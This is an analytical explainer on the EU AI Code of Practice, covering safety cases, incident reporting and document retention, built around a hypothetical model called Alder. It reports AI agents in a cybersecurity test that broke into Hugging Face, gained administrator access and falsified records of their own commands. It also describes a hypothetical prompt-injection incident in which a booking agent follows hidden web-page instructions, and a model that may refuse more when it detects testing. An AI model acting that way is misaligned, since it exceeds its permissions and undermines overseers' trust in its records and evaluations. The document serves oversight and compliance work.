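The argument in a Model Report that risk is acceptable comes close to a safety case, though the Code does not use that term. Samwald and colleagues want this argument to include the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold.

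A simple safety case for Alder could go like this:

1. The claim is that the chat assistant does not materially increase the chance that a beginner could make a biological weapon.
2. Alder may be as good as the average virologist at troubleshooting experiments, so the claim can't rest on a lack of ability.
3. The filter and the refusal training together stop 86% of disguised requests, but a user can try again. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.86^20 ≈ 95%.
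4. The developer therefore suspends an account after three failed attempts. This cuts the chance of getting an answer before suspension to 1 − 0.86^3 ≈ 36%.
5. A beginner would need many correct answers, as well as materials and practical skill, so an occasional answer adds little.

Setting out the argument makes its weak points easier to find. The argument depends heavily on suspending accounts, so the file needs an entry for that mitigation, including how easily a suspended user can open a new account. The last step also needs evidence, perhaps from a study of beginners working with the model. The claim covers only the chat assistant. The filter does not cover the API, so the developer must extend the filter, restrict API access or make a separate argument.

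The developer can now state what would make it reconsider its decision. It might do so if more than 14% of disguised requests got past both safeguards, or if a study showed that a few answers were enough to help a beginner significantly. If either happens after release, the Code requires the developer to update its Model Report.

Safety cases are usually criticised because the people who write them often want to release the product. They may look for evidence that supports a conclusion they have already reached, and a neat argument can make weak evidence look stronger. An independent reviewer who tries to refute the case can help, if the objections and the developer's replies stay in the file. But a reviewer cannot fix a case that relies on misleading tests. For example, if Alder refused more often because it detected that it was being tested, the 86% is too high.

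### Recording a serious incident

Even a good safety case can turn out to be wrong, so signatories must also track, document and report serious incidents. Samwald and colleagues list nine items that signatories must record to the best of their knowledge. The table shows these items for an invented incident involving the travel company that uses Alder. We assume the financial loss is large enough to count as serious harm to property.

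| Item | Entry for the booking incident |
|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates | 3 to 5 September |
| 2. Harm and who suffered it | 3,000 customers, with €2.4 million of unwanted tickets |
| 3. Chain of events | The booking agent read a web page with hidden instructions and bought tickets; customers complained; the company switched off the payment tool |
| 4. Model involved | Alder 1.2, through the API |
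| 5. Material on the model's involvement | Server logs with the system prompt, web pages, tool calls and answers |
| 6. The developer's response | Warned other API customers; began building a check on web pages |
| 7. Recommendations to the authorities | Warn companies whose AI agents can make payments |
| 8. Root cause, including inputs, outputs and failed mitigations | Alder followed instructions from a web page; no filter checked the page; the agent could pay without asking the customer |
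| 9. Related patterns from monitoring | 14 near misses in August, in agents that had no payment tool |

The initial report covers the first seven items. Its deadline depends on the harm and runs from the day the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved:

| Harm | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
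| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A signatory needs only a reasonable suspicion that its model caused the harm, so it should record when its staff first learned that the model might be involved, as well as when the incident happened.

Suppose Alder's developer learns of the unwanted tickets on 8 September. Its initial report is due by 23 September. If it reports that day and the incident is still unresolved four weeks later, it must send an update by 21 October. An incident is resolved once the signatory has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to deal with the underlying risk. If that happens on 30 October, the final report, with all nine items, is due by 29 December. The developer must keep the incident records for at least five years.

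If the developer does not know everything by these dates, it must record what is missing. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so the developer has one less reason to delay reporting.

The ninth item is the easiest to neglect because it depends on recording events that caused no serious harm, which the Code calls near misses. In August, fourteen agents followed hidden instructions but couldn't spend any money. If nobody had logged those cases, the developer would have had no warning that month and couldn't have reported a pattern in September.

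### How investigators reconstructed the Hugging Face incident

The most thoroughly documented AI incident began in July 2026, when OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. The AI agents taking the test were supposed to work separately, but many communicated through an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let two staff members from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, examine records at its offices for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

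The investigators relied mainly on a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and unedited reasoning. They pieced together the copy's 1.2 million entries into more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

The two kinds of record were much more useful together. The board contained the messages, and the transcripts showed which agent wrote each one, which agents read it and what they did next. With both, the investigators could trace the credentials used in the attack back to one agent and see how other agents took on coordinating roles.

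The agents' reasoning helped explain their motives. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. About 60 mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' work. The researchers had no time to check these classifications in detail. But someone who saw only a log of actions could easily have assumed that the agents were simply stealing the answers.

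Important records were missing or unreliable:

| Problem | Effect on the investigation | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts gave only approximate start and end times | The investigators had to estimate when each action happened | An exact time for every action |
| Resets erased some activity, and some transcripts ended early | The transcripts captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board | Logs stored outside the environment that resets |
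| Agents also communicated elsewhere | The copy of the board did not contain every message | Logs from every service that agents could reach |
| Agents falsified records of some of their own commands | At least 96 transcripts contained false entries; those found were small tests, but subtler ones could have escaped notice | A separate log that agents could not alter |
| OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system holding it | The investigators thought tampering unlikely but could not rule it out | A protected copy made as soon as the company noticed the attack |
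| Many agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July | The investigators did not know why | A record of what ended each run |

The investigators estimated the missing times by interpolating between moments when a tool had shown an agent the current time. OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 actions so that the investigators could check the method.

What the investigators found depended on how OpenAI selected the transcripts. OpenAI first supplied about 285, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later calculated that these contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, it provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, including some from the first set, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the board. The investigators learned only then that agents had successfully falsified parts of their transcripts.

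To test whether the final set was complete, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that wrote them. They found the exact action behind 93 messages and the likely author of six more. Any developer could run the same check on its incident file and record the result. Without that result, a regulator that receives a thousand transcripts can't tell whether they are nearly all of the evidence or a small part of it.

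Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so nobody could have read them all in the time available. The investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI. The model made errors and sometimes described malicious behaviour too charitably. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. When a developer uses AI to investigate an incident, its report should identify the model and explain how people checked its work.

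OpenAI also set limits on the investigation. It chose the dates and could remove any non-public information from the report, although Wijk and colleagues say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called these terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The criticism is strongest for the questions that OpenAI excluded, such as whether its safeguards were effective and how agents later compromised its own systems. The investigators had unusually good access to information about how the agents behaved during the attack.

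If the Code's reporting rules covered this incident, a breach of this kind would have required an initial report within five days. OpenAI said the main model involved was a research model not intended for production. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 covers released models but only some internal ones, so it may not have covered this incident. The investigators did not receive a nearly complete set of transcripts until mid-August, so an early report could have given the dates, the harm and the models involved, but hardly a reliable root cause.

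Other companies need such records too. eWeek reports that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. METR wants AI companies to log agents' misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious cases in depth, preferably with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

OpenAI's timeline shows why the less serious cases belong in the log. Its researchers told the investigators that the models had been improvising message boards since at least May. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents caused an outage, and OpenAI paused a number of evaluations while it dealt with a security flaw. It approved a restart on 7 July, and by the next day agents were communicating again. A record of that approval should show whether the approvers knew about the earlier message boards and why they expected the agents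 to behave differently.

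## Working out how long each record must be kept

A signatory can't give its whole file one deletion date, because the Code sets three retention periods:

- Under Measure 10.1, the signatory keeps its detailed descriptions of the architecture, integration, evaluations and safety mitigations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.
- Under Measure 1.1, it keeps earlier versions of the Model Documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market.
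- Under Measure 9.4, it keeps records of serious incidents for at least five years from the date of the record or the date of the incident, whichever is later.

Other duties, such as a court order to preserve evidence, can require the company to keep a record for longer.

### When the ten years start

The ten-year period starts when the provider first makes the model available in the EU, which may be later than its release elsewhere. Oliver and Bommasani give the two dates separate fields in the Model Documentation Form. Suppose the developer of Alder launches the model in the United States on 15 June 2026 and in the EU on 1 October 2026. It must keep the records until 1 October 2036. If it counts from the American launch, it will delete them three and a half months too early.

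The ten years can also start before any public launch, because the European Commission counts some internal use as placing a model on the market. If the developer had used Alder since August 2026 to rank job applicants in Germany, the ten years would arguably have started then. A developer that is unsure of the start date should have its documentation ready by the earliest plausible date and count the ten years from the latest plausible date.

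Under Measure 10.1, the ten years also run from release for older models, although their providers have until August 2027 to comply. The provider of a model released on 1 June 2024 could delete the descriptions in June 2034, less than seven years after the deadline for writing them.

### A model released in 2026 and updated in 2029

Suppose the developer releases an upgrade, Alder 2, on 1 October 2029. It has new fine-tuning and mitigations but the same pre-training, so the Commission would treat it as the same model and the original ten-year period would still apply. The developer could delete its records on the upgrade in October 2036, only seven years after releasing it. If Alder 2 came from a new pre-training run, it would be a new model, and the developer would have to keep its records until October 2039.

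A developer that updates a model u years after its EU release must keep the update's records for at least 10 − u years. If the model was released in October 2026, the developer would have to keep records on an April 2036 update for only six months.

The Code could be read as requiring a longer period. In the glossary, Samwald and colleagues write that "model" refers to the relevant version or versions, as the context requires. The ten years for Alder 2 could then start when that version went on the market and end in October 2039.

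The case for 2036 is stronger because the Code adopts the Act's definition of placing on the market, under which each model is placed on the market only once. Measure 1.1 also sets a single starting date for "updated versions of the same model". Still, a developer that keeps the upgrade's records until 2039 complies under either interpretation.

If Alder is still on the market after ten years, the developer can delete superseded documentation but not the current version, which it must keep up to date throughout the model's lifecycle. The Commission considers the lifecycle to include the model's use as well as its availability. It is unclear when the lifecycle of a downloadable model ends, because people may keep using their copies for decades.

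When another company modifies a model heavily enough to become a provider, it must keep its own documentation for ten years from the release of the modified model. If a company released such a modified version of Alder on 1 October 2032, its ten years would end in October 2042, but its documentation would have to cover only the modification. Alder's developer could delete the description of the original model in October 2036. For the next six years, a regulator might be able to obtain a description of the changes but not of the original model.

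### Records without a clear period

Measure 1.1 expressly requires signatories to keep superseded versions of the Model Documentation. Measure 10.1 is less explicit about the detailed descriptions, requiring signatories to keep them up to date and to retain the "documentation". A company would still have only a weak argument for overwriting old descriptions, because signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. For example, someone investigating a harmful answer that Alder gave in 2027 would need to know how the misuse filter worked then.

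It is also uncertain how long signatories must keep records of key decisions. In Measure 10.1, the ten-year rule comes straight after the list of four descriptions. The later paragraph on key decisions and the reasons for choosing particular methods sets no period. Read literally, the measure applies the ten years only to the descriptions. But signatories keep track of their decisions so that they can prove to the AI Office that they followed the Code, and they may need that proof for as long as they keep the descriptions.

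Measures 9.4 and 10.1 do not name the Framework or the Model Report, or specify whether a "detailed description" of an evaluation includes the raw transcripts. It is sensible to keep all of this material for ten years, because without it a reader could see the developer's conclusions but not check the reasons for them.

A Framework usually covers several models, so the developer should keep each version until the retention periods for all the models it covered have ended. If the same version applied to Alder and to a model that the developer released in March 2028, the developer should keep it until March 2038.

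### Providers that have not signed

Article 53 sets no retention period for the technical documentation. The Act's ten-year period for general-purpose models is in Article 54(3)(b), which covers only the copy that a non-EU provider's EU representative must keep.

A provider's position therefore depends on where it is based and what it has signed:

| Provider | Rule that sets the ten years |
|---|---|
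| Full signatory based in the EU | Measures 1.1 and 10.1 |
| Full signatory based elsewhere | Measures 1.1 and 10.1, plus Article 54 for the representative's copy |
| xAI, an American company that signed only the safety chapter | Measure 10.1, plus Article 54 |
| Non-signatory based outside the EU | Article 54 only |
| Non-signatory based in the EU | None stated |

A European company that has not signed the Code could argue that it may delete its documentation as soon as it withdraws the model. This would be risky, because the company would have destroyed its best evidence if the Commission later questioned whether it had complied while the model was on sale. Keeping the documentation for ten years is safer here too, since that is the period the Act sets for the same documents when the provider is foreign.

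Under Article 54, a representative that believes the provider is breaching its obligations must end the arrangement and inform the AI Office. The article does not specify what happens to the representative's copy of the documentation. The contract should require the representative to pass the copy to its successor, so that there is no break in the ten-year retention period.

### Incident records

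Each document about an incident can have its own deletion date. Suppose the travel company's booking agents bought the unwanted tickets between 3 and 5 September 2027. Measure 9.4 doesn't specify whether a three-day incident is dated by its first or last day, so the developer uses the last.

| Document | Date of the document | Keep at least until |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of earlier near misses | August 2027 | 5 September 2032 |
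| Server logs of the purchases | 3 to 5 September 2027 | 5 September 2032 |
| Initial report | 23 September 2027 | 23 September 2032 |
| Final report | 29 December 2027 | 29 December 2032 |

The near-miss logs predate the incident, so they must be kept for five years from the incident. The reports came after it, so their five years run from the date of each report. The developer can avoid tracking every document separately by keeping the whole file until the last date, 29 December 2032.

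Even that may be too early to delete some of the documents. After the incident, the developer added a check on the web pages that Alder reads, and it must keep its description of this mitigation until October 2036. If the developer deletes the incident file in 2032, the description will show that the check exists, but perhaps not which attack it was meant to stop or how the attack worked. The developer should at least copy the root-cause analysis into the ten-year records.

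If an incident happens more than five years after a model's release, the five-year period for keeping the incident records ends after the ten-year period for the rest of the file. For a model released in 2026, the developer could delete the descriptions of the model in 2036 but would have to keep the records of a March 2034 incident until at least March 2039. It should keep the relevant descriptions too, since an incident report is hard to understand without them.

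Measure 9.4 does not override other EU law. Server logs can contain customers' names and messages, so data-protection rules may require the developer to remove some personal details before the five years end.

### New York and California

New York's RAISE Act originally had a much broader retention rule than it has now. The governor signed the Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

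The December text is available as *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. It required large developers to keep an unredacted copy of their safety and security protocol, including the dates of any revisions, "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years". They also had to keep details of their tests and results for the same period, with enough information for outsiders to replicate the testing procedure.

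The definition of "deploy" could have made this period very long because it included the developer's own use of the model, except for purposes such as training, evaluation and legal compliance. If a company stopped selling a model but kept using it to answer customers' emails, the final five years of the period would not have begun.

The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced these rules with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model, and large ones must also publish a safety framework. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If they do, they must keep the unredacted information for five years. The new version doesn't separately require developers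 to keep test records, and a developer that redacts nothing doesn't have to keep any records under it.

California's rule is almost identical. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years. Both statutes apply the rule to every document that a developer publishes under the same section, so it covers the safety framework as well as transparency reports, although the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* mentions New York's rule only in connection with the reports.

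Neither statute specifies when the five years start. The most natural date is the day the developer publishes the redacted document, because that is when the duty first arises. Each revised framework with redactions would then have its own five-year period. New York's new oversight office can issue rules to implement the Act, and could use them to settle the question.

California and New York now list the violations that can lead to a civil penalty, and neither list includes failing to keep unredacted information. The penalties apply only to large developers, with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California, and in New York $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Enforcement was stronger under New York's original Act, which allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first breach of its transparency section, including the retention rules, and $30 million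 for later ones.

A retention period can still become enforceable indirectly, because both states penalise large developers that fail to follow their own safety frameworks. If such a developer promises in its framework to keep its test records for ten years and deletes them after six, the attorney general could seek a penalty.

### Ten years from release or five years after deployment

New York's original formula counts the retention period from the end of a model's deployment, while the EU counts it from the start. If a developer deploys a model for d years, it would have to keep records from the model's release for 10 years under the EU rule and d + 5 years under New York's original rule. The two periods are equal when d is 5.

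| Years of deployment | Ten years from release | Deployment plus five years | Longer period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 6 years | EU, by 4 years |
| 3 | 10 years | 8 years | EU, by 2 years |
| 5 | 10 years | 10 years | Equal |
| 7 | 10 years | 12 years | New York's original rule, by 2 years |
| 10 | 10 years | 15 years | New York's original rule, by 5 years |

Suppose Alder's developer withdraws it and stops using it on 1 October 2033, after seven years. Under the EU rule, the developer can delete the descriptions three years later, in October 2036. Under New York's original formula, a company would have had to wait until October 2038. Alder is below the American compute threshold, so the formula would not have applied to it.

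The EU rule usually requires longer retention than New York's for a model that a developer replaces quickly. But the Commission defines a model broadly, which makes long deployments more likely. If a developer upgraded Alder for twelve years without a new pre-training run, the EU's minimum period for the original descriptions would end while people were still using the latest version, whereas New York's formula would require the developer to keep them until five years after the last use.

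### Deletion dates for Alder

The table combines these rules, assuming the developer has signed the whole Code, is based outside the EU and withdraws Alder in October 2033. Each deletion date is the day after the relevant anniversary, to avoid any dispute about whether the last day counts.

| Record | Rule | Start of the clock | Earliest deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed descriptions, including those for Alder 2 | Measure 10.1 | EU release, 1 October 2026 | 2 October 2036 |
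| Earlier versions of the Model Documentation | Measure 1.1 | EU release, 1 October 2026 | 2 October 2036 |
| Final version of the Model Documentation | No period in Article 53 or Measure 1.1 | EU release is a sensible choice | 2 October 2036, as a precaution |
| Representative's copy of the Annex XI documentation | Article 54(3)(b) | EU release, 1 October 2026 | 2 October 2036 |
| Key decisions and reasons for choosing methods | Measure 10.1, with no clear period | EU release is a sensible choice | 2 October 2036, as a precaution |
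| File on the booking incident | Measure 9.4 | Final report, 29 December 2027 | 30 December 2032 |
| For a larger model: unredacted version of a report published on 1 March 2027 | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Not stated; probably publication | 2 March 2032 |

Developers are most likely to go wrong in these ways:

- Counting from the date on the file. Many document systems delete files automatically a set time after someone creates them. Alder's biology evaluation ended on 29 May 2026, so a ten-year setting would delete the results four months too early. The system needs to use the model's EU release date.
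- Filing a new model as an upgrade. If a successor with its own pre-training run goes into Alder's folder because it has a similar name, the developer will delete its records too early. The opposite mistake, restarting the clock for every upgrade, only means keeping records longer than the Code requires.
- Adopting the American five years for the whole company. The American rules cover only information that a developer has removed from published documents. A developer that applied the same period to all its records would delete Alder's descriptions in 2031, five years too early.
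- Assuming that the EU records cover the American duty. The four descriptions don't necessarily include the exact passages that a developer removed from its American framework or transparency report, so it has to keep the original text as well.
- Citing Article 18 of the AI Act as the source of the ten years. That article also sets a ten-year period, but for the providers of high-risk AI systems. A company that builds such a system on Alder has its own documentation to keep, and its clock starts when its system goes on the market or into service, not when Alder does.

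## Why ten years, and the case for longer or shorter

Neither the final Code nor its second and third drafts explain why signatories must keep their documentation for ten years. The drafts show how the period came to be ten years, and other EU laws make some explanations more likely than others, but the drafters' reasons have to be inferred.

### How the periods changed during drafting

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission dates to 19 December 2024, set a retention period only for incident records. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* followed in March 2025 and the final Code in July.

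| Record | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier versions of the Model Documentation | No period | Ten years after the model's withdrawal | Ten years after its EU release |
| Safety records | No period | At least 12 months after the model's withdrawal | At least ten years after its EU release |
| Incident records | At least 12 months | At least 36 months | At least five years |

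The drafters gave a reason for only one of these changes. A note in the third draft explains that stakeholders found 12 months too short for incident records, so the drafters raised the period to 36 months. The note does not explain why 36 months would be enough, and the final Code gives no reason for the later increase to five years. The third draft's note on the safety records describes how the drafters simplified the list of documents, but not why they chose 12 months.

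The *Code of Practice* (2025) states what the records are for. Under Measure 1.3, signatories retain documented information "as evidence of compliance with obligations in the AI Act" (quoted from the web edition by Alexander Zacherl, one of the Code's vice-chairs). Both drafts use almost the same phrase, even though the second set no retention period for this documentation. The recital on lost incident information in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives companies a reason to start keeping records early, but doesn't help to decide when they may delete them.

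Under the third draft, if the developer had withdrawn Alder in October 2033, it would have had to keep old versions of the Model Documentation until October 2043, but could have deleted its Framework and Model Reports in October 2034. It could therefore have deleted the evidence about severe risks nine years before the details of licences and input sizes. This may have happened because different working groups were responsible for transparency and governance.

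The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also suggests where the ten-year period in Measure 10.1 came from. In its transparency section, the Model Documentation Form included the detailed descriptions of the architecture, the surrounding system and the evaluations, so the ten-year rule covered earlier versions of those descriptions. The final Code moved the descriptions to the safety chapter, and the drafters may simply have moved the ten-year period with them.

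### The ten-year convention in EU product law

The ten-year period most likely comes from the AI Act. Article 18's rule for high-risk AI systems runs "for a period ending 10 years after" they are placed on the market. The third draft of the Code used the same phrase but counted from withdrawal. The drafters later changed the starting point to placing on the market, so the Code matched Article 18 and the period that Article 54 sets for a foreign provider's EU representative.

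The drafters had listed alignment with the Act among their principles and were under pressure to follow it more closely. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, complained that some provisions went "beyond AI Act requirements". The complaint was general, so it is weak evidence about the retention period, although a period that started at withdrawal did go beyond the Act.

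The Act follows an older convention. Decision 768/2008/EC is the template that EU legislators use for rules on products such as toys, lifts and radio equipment. Its standard procedures require manufacturers to keep their technical documentation for ten years after the product goes on the market. Its model article on manufacturers' duties leaves the period for legislators to set in proportion to the product's lifecycle and level of risk, and they have usually chosen ten years. The AI Act's recitals do not explain why the same period suits AI.

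A shared convention has some value even without a better reason behind it. A company that supplies both a model and a high-risk system built on it can keep both sets of records for the same number of years, and regulators already know the rule.

But the ten years start at a different point for a model than for a physical product. The Commission's *Blue Guide* to EU product rules explains that each individual item is placed on the market separately. A company that sells the same toaster from 2026 to 2033 must therefore keep its documentation until 2043, ten years after it sold the last one. A model is placed on the market only once, so if Alder's developer offers it for the same seven years, the developer can delete the documentation in 2036. Under the third draft, the developer would have had to keep Alder's Model Documentation until 2043 as well.

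The convention is the best explanation for why the period is ten years. It does not justify the period's starting point, because the rule was written for goods that companies sell one at a time, and the Act applies it to models, which companies release once.

### Claims for damages

Ten years is also the usual limit for claims over defective products. The EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive set it on the grounds that products age, safety standards rise and science advances, so producers should not be liable for ever. Its replacement, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. Article 17 keeps the ten-year limit but allows 25 years if someone could not sue in time because a personal injury was slow to appear.

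The new directive also gives companies a reason to keep evidence. Under Article 9, once a claimant shows that their claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal". If the company doesn't disclose it, Article 10 requires the court to presume the product was defective, although the company can try to rebut this.

Suppose Alder's developer releases a new model on 1 March 2028, and another company builds it into a workplace safety app. The app wrongly advises a workshop that it can use a solvent without ventilation. A worker who faints and breaks an arm that week normally has three years to sue after learning of the injury, the defect and who is responsible, with a final deadline of March 2038. A worker who develops cancer from the solvent in 2046 could have until March 2053. The developer may delete the model's file in March 2038, so a claim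 could arrive almost 15 years after the file is gone.

If a developer deleted its file when the Code allowed, it is unclear whether a court would presume a defect. The developer can argue that the evidence was no longer at its disposal, but a court might be less sympathetic if the developer knew that a claim was likely. Even without the presumption, the developer would have lost its best evidence that the model was safe.

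Alder itself went on the market in October 2026, before the new directive applied, and lawyers have long disputed whether the old one covers software. A later update could bring it under the new directive. If the upgrade to Alder 2 counts as a substantial modification, the ten-year period for claims would run from October 2029 to October 2039, ending three years after the developer could delete its records of the upgrade.

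The Code cites only the AI Act as the basis for its documentation duties, and the records go to the AI Office, not to claimants. Its drafters could still have had product liability in mind, since the EU adopted the new directive in October 2024. But ten years is slightly too short for that purpose, because someone can sue on the last possible day and the company may learn of the claim only after it has deleted the file. A rule designed around liability would probably have added at least a few months.

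### Fines from the Commission

Another ten-year limit applies to fines. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out in Article 10 how long the Commission has to fine a provider:

- It has five years from the day of the breach. If the breach continues or the provider repeats it, the five years start when it stops.
- Any action the Commission takes in its investigation restarts the five years. Examples are asking for documents, requesting access to the model, inviting the provider to a structured dialogue and opening proceedings.
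- However often the period restarts, it normally ends ten years after the breach stopped. It can last longer only if the provider challenges the Commission's decision in the EU's Court of Justice, which stops the clock until the case ends.

The ten-year ceiling matches the Code's retention period but cannot be the reason for it, because the Commission adopted the regulation on 20 July 2026, a year after the Code appeared. The Code's drafters might have expected a similar rule, since the EU's competition rules and its Digital Services Act already combined a five-year period with a ten-year ceiling. However, nothing in the drafts suggests they had this in mind.

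The two periods also start at different times. Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 October 2026 without an adequate risk assessment, never corrects this, and withdraws the model on 1 October 2031. We assume the breach ends with the withdrawal.

1. The Commission initially has until October 2036 to impose a fine. The developer's ten-year retention period ends in the same month.
2. In September 2036, the Commission asks for documents. This gives it another five years, until September 2041.
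3. The Commission makes another request in 2040. This would add five more years, but the ceiling ends the period in October 2041.

The Commission could therefore fine the developer until October 2041, five years after the developer could have deleted the file under the Code. In this example, the developer at least knows from the September 2036 request that it should keep its records, because failing to supply documents that the Commission has formally requested can itself lead to a fine.

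A developer whose model stays on the market longer may get no warning. If the breach lasts for all d years that the model is available, the Commission has until d + 5 years after release to take its first action, and until d + 10 years at the latest to impose a fine.

| Years on the market | Last fine without an earlier step by the Commission | Last fine under the ceiling | Ten-year retention ends |
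|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Year 7 | Year 12 | Year 10 |
| 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 10 |
| 7 | Year 12 | Year 17 | Year 10 |
| 10 | Year 15 | Year 20 | Year 10 |

Alder is on the market for seven years. If its developer had been in breach throughout, the Commission could still ask about it for the first time in September 2038, nearly two years after the developer had deleted the file, as the Code allows. Because the Commission has to prove the breach, the deletion would help a developer that had something to hide, but it would also leave a developer that had done nothing wrong without the documents to show it.

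The gap is hard to reconcile with the purpose in Measure 1.3. If companies keep records as evidence of compliance, they should keep them for as long as the Commission can penalise non-compliance. Ten years from release is long enough only for models that leave the market within five years, provided the Commission has not restarted the limitation period.

### Medical devices, clinical trials and aircraft

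Other industries where mistakes can kill people keep records for different periods, and none of the three in this table counts the period from first release. The laws mostly don't give reasons for the length, so the last column is partly inference.

| Records | Minimum period | Start of the clock | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, Regulation (EU) 2017/745 | 10 years, or 15 for implants | The last device goes on the market | Patients keep using devices after sales end, and implants stay in the body |
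| Clinical trials, Regulation (EU) No 536/2014 | 25 years | The trial ends | Side effects and doubts about the data can emerge much later |
| Aircraft designs, EU airworthiness rules | No fixed number | Not applicable | Engineers need the design data and test reports to keep the aircraft safe to fly |

Emergo by UL, a consultancy for medical device companies, describes the Code's ten-year period as in line with the device rules. The number is the same, but device companies must keep their records for longer in practice. If a company sells a device for seven years, it must keep the documentation for 17 years after the first sale, or 22 years for an implant. A developer that offers a model for seven years needs to keep its records for only ten.

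Clinical trials are the closest comparison for a model's evaluations. In both cases, a company tests its own product and relies on the results to show that it is safe enough. Companies keep trial records so that authorities can check how the trial was run and whether the data are reliable, much as the AI Office might check a model's test transcripts. A 2005 EU directive required essential trial documents to be kept for at least five years, and the EU later raised the minimum to 25.

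Clinical trials, however, expose people to drugs whose effects may take decades to appear, and doctors may still be prescribing those drugs by then. Most language model evaluations don't expose people to anything, and the developer may replace the model within a year or two. It is therefore hard to justify keeping records of every model evaluation for 25 years, although a model in medical use has more in common with a drug.

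The aviation rule has the clearest logic. Companies must keep design data while aircraft of that design are still flying, so the duty lasts as long as the need. The disadvantage is that nobody knows in advance when the duty will end. This is tolerable for aircraft because national registers record which ones exist, but there is no such register for downloaded copies of a model.

### The case for a shorter period

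AI models go out of date much faster than aircraft. By 2036, Alder will probably be far behind the best models, and its developer may have no staff left who worked on it. Details such as the threshold of a misuse filter will be of little use to anyone designing a new filter.

But a regulator may still need to know how the developer behaved in 2027, whether or not the model is still any good. Old records can also support safety claims about newer models. If the developer releases a model in October 2031 on the grounds that it is similarly safe to Alder, it must keep the new model's evaluations until October 2041. But it could delete Alder's results, which the comparison depends on, five years earlier.

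Cost is a weaker objection to the ten-year period than it first appears. According to the submission in the German lobby register, parts of the third draft would use up "finite risk management resources" without clear benefit. That may be a fair criticism of having to write long documents, but keeping them for ten years instead of five adds little work for the people who manage risk. The larger cost may come in a lawsuit or an investigation, when lawyers have to search everything the company has kept. Indexing the records well reduces that cost, and the records may also help the company win.

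The longer a company keeps a secret, the more time someone has to steal it. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone steals the file, and that the years are independent. The chance of at least one theft over n years is:

1 − 0.99^n

This gives about 5% over five years, 10% over ten and 22% over 25. The harm from a theft also changes with time. Alder's architecture would interest competitors in 2027 but hardly anyone in 2036. A transcript that explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous might be just as harmful in 2036, or more so if the necessary equipment has become cheaper. The risk of theft is therefore a good reason to delete the most hazardous transcripts early or protect them better, but not to delete the rest of the file.

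Privacy also matters more for some records than for others. EU data-protection law does not let companies keep personal data for longer than they need it. Descriptions of the architecture and mitigations need hardly any personal data apart from the names of the people who made decisions, but server logs may contain details of users' medical or financial problems. The developer can often remove names and account numbers and keep the rest, but a detailed conversation can identify someone even without a name. The developer may then have to choose between a complete record and the user's privacy, so a shorter period for raw logs makes sense.

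### The case for a longer period

Some harms, like the injury to the worker exposed to the solvent, take more than ten years to appear, and EU legislators allow for such cases with a 25-year limit for latent injuries. But keeping the model's file for 25 years would not help the worker much unless someone had also kept the app's answer. The file might show that the model often gave bad advice about chemicals, but not what advice this workshop received in 2028. The company that runs the app is more likely to have had that record, and the Code doesn't apply to that company. A longer period would be more useful for harms that affect many people in the same way, because the developer's tests could then show a pattern.

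Models with downloadable weights raise a different problem because the developer can't recall the copies. The drafters recognised this in the second draft. Under that draft, signatories could generally stop assessing a model's risks after retiring it, but providers of open-source models would have continued to monitor theirs. Suppose a hospital still runs a copy of a 2026 model in 2038, and researchers discover that models trained on a certain dataset give dangerous advice about children's doses. The hospital would want to know whether its model was trained on that dataset, but the developer may have deleted the record of its training data two years earlier.

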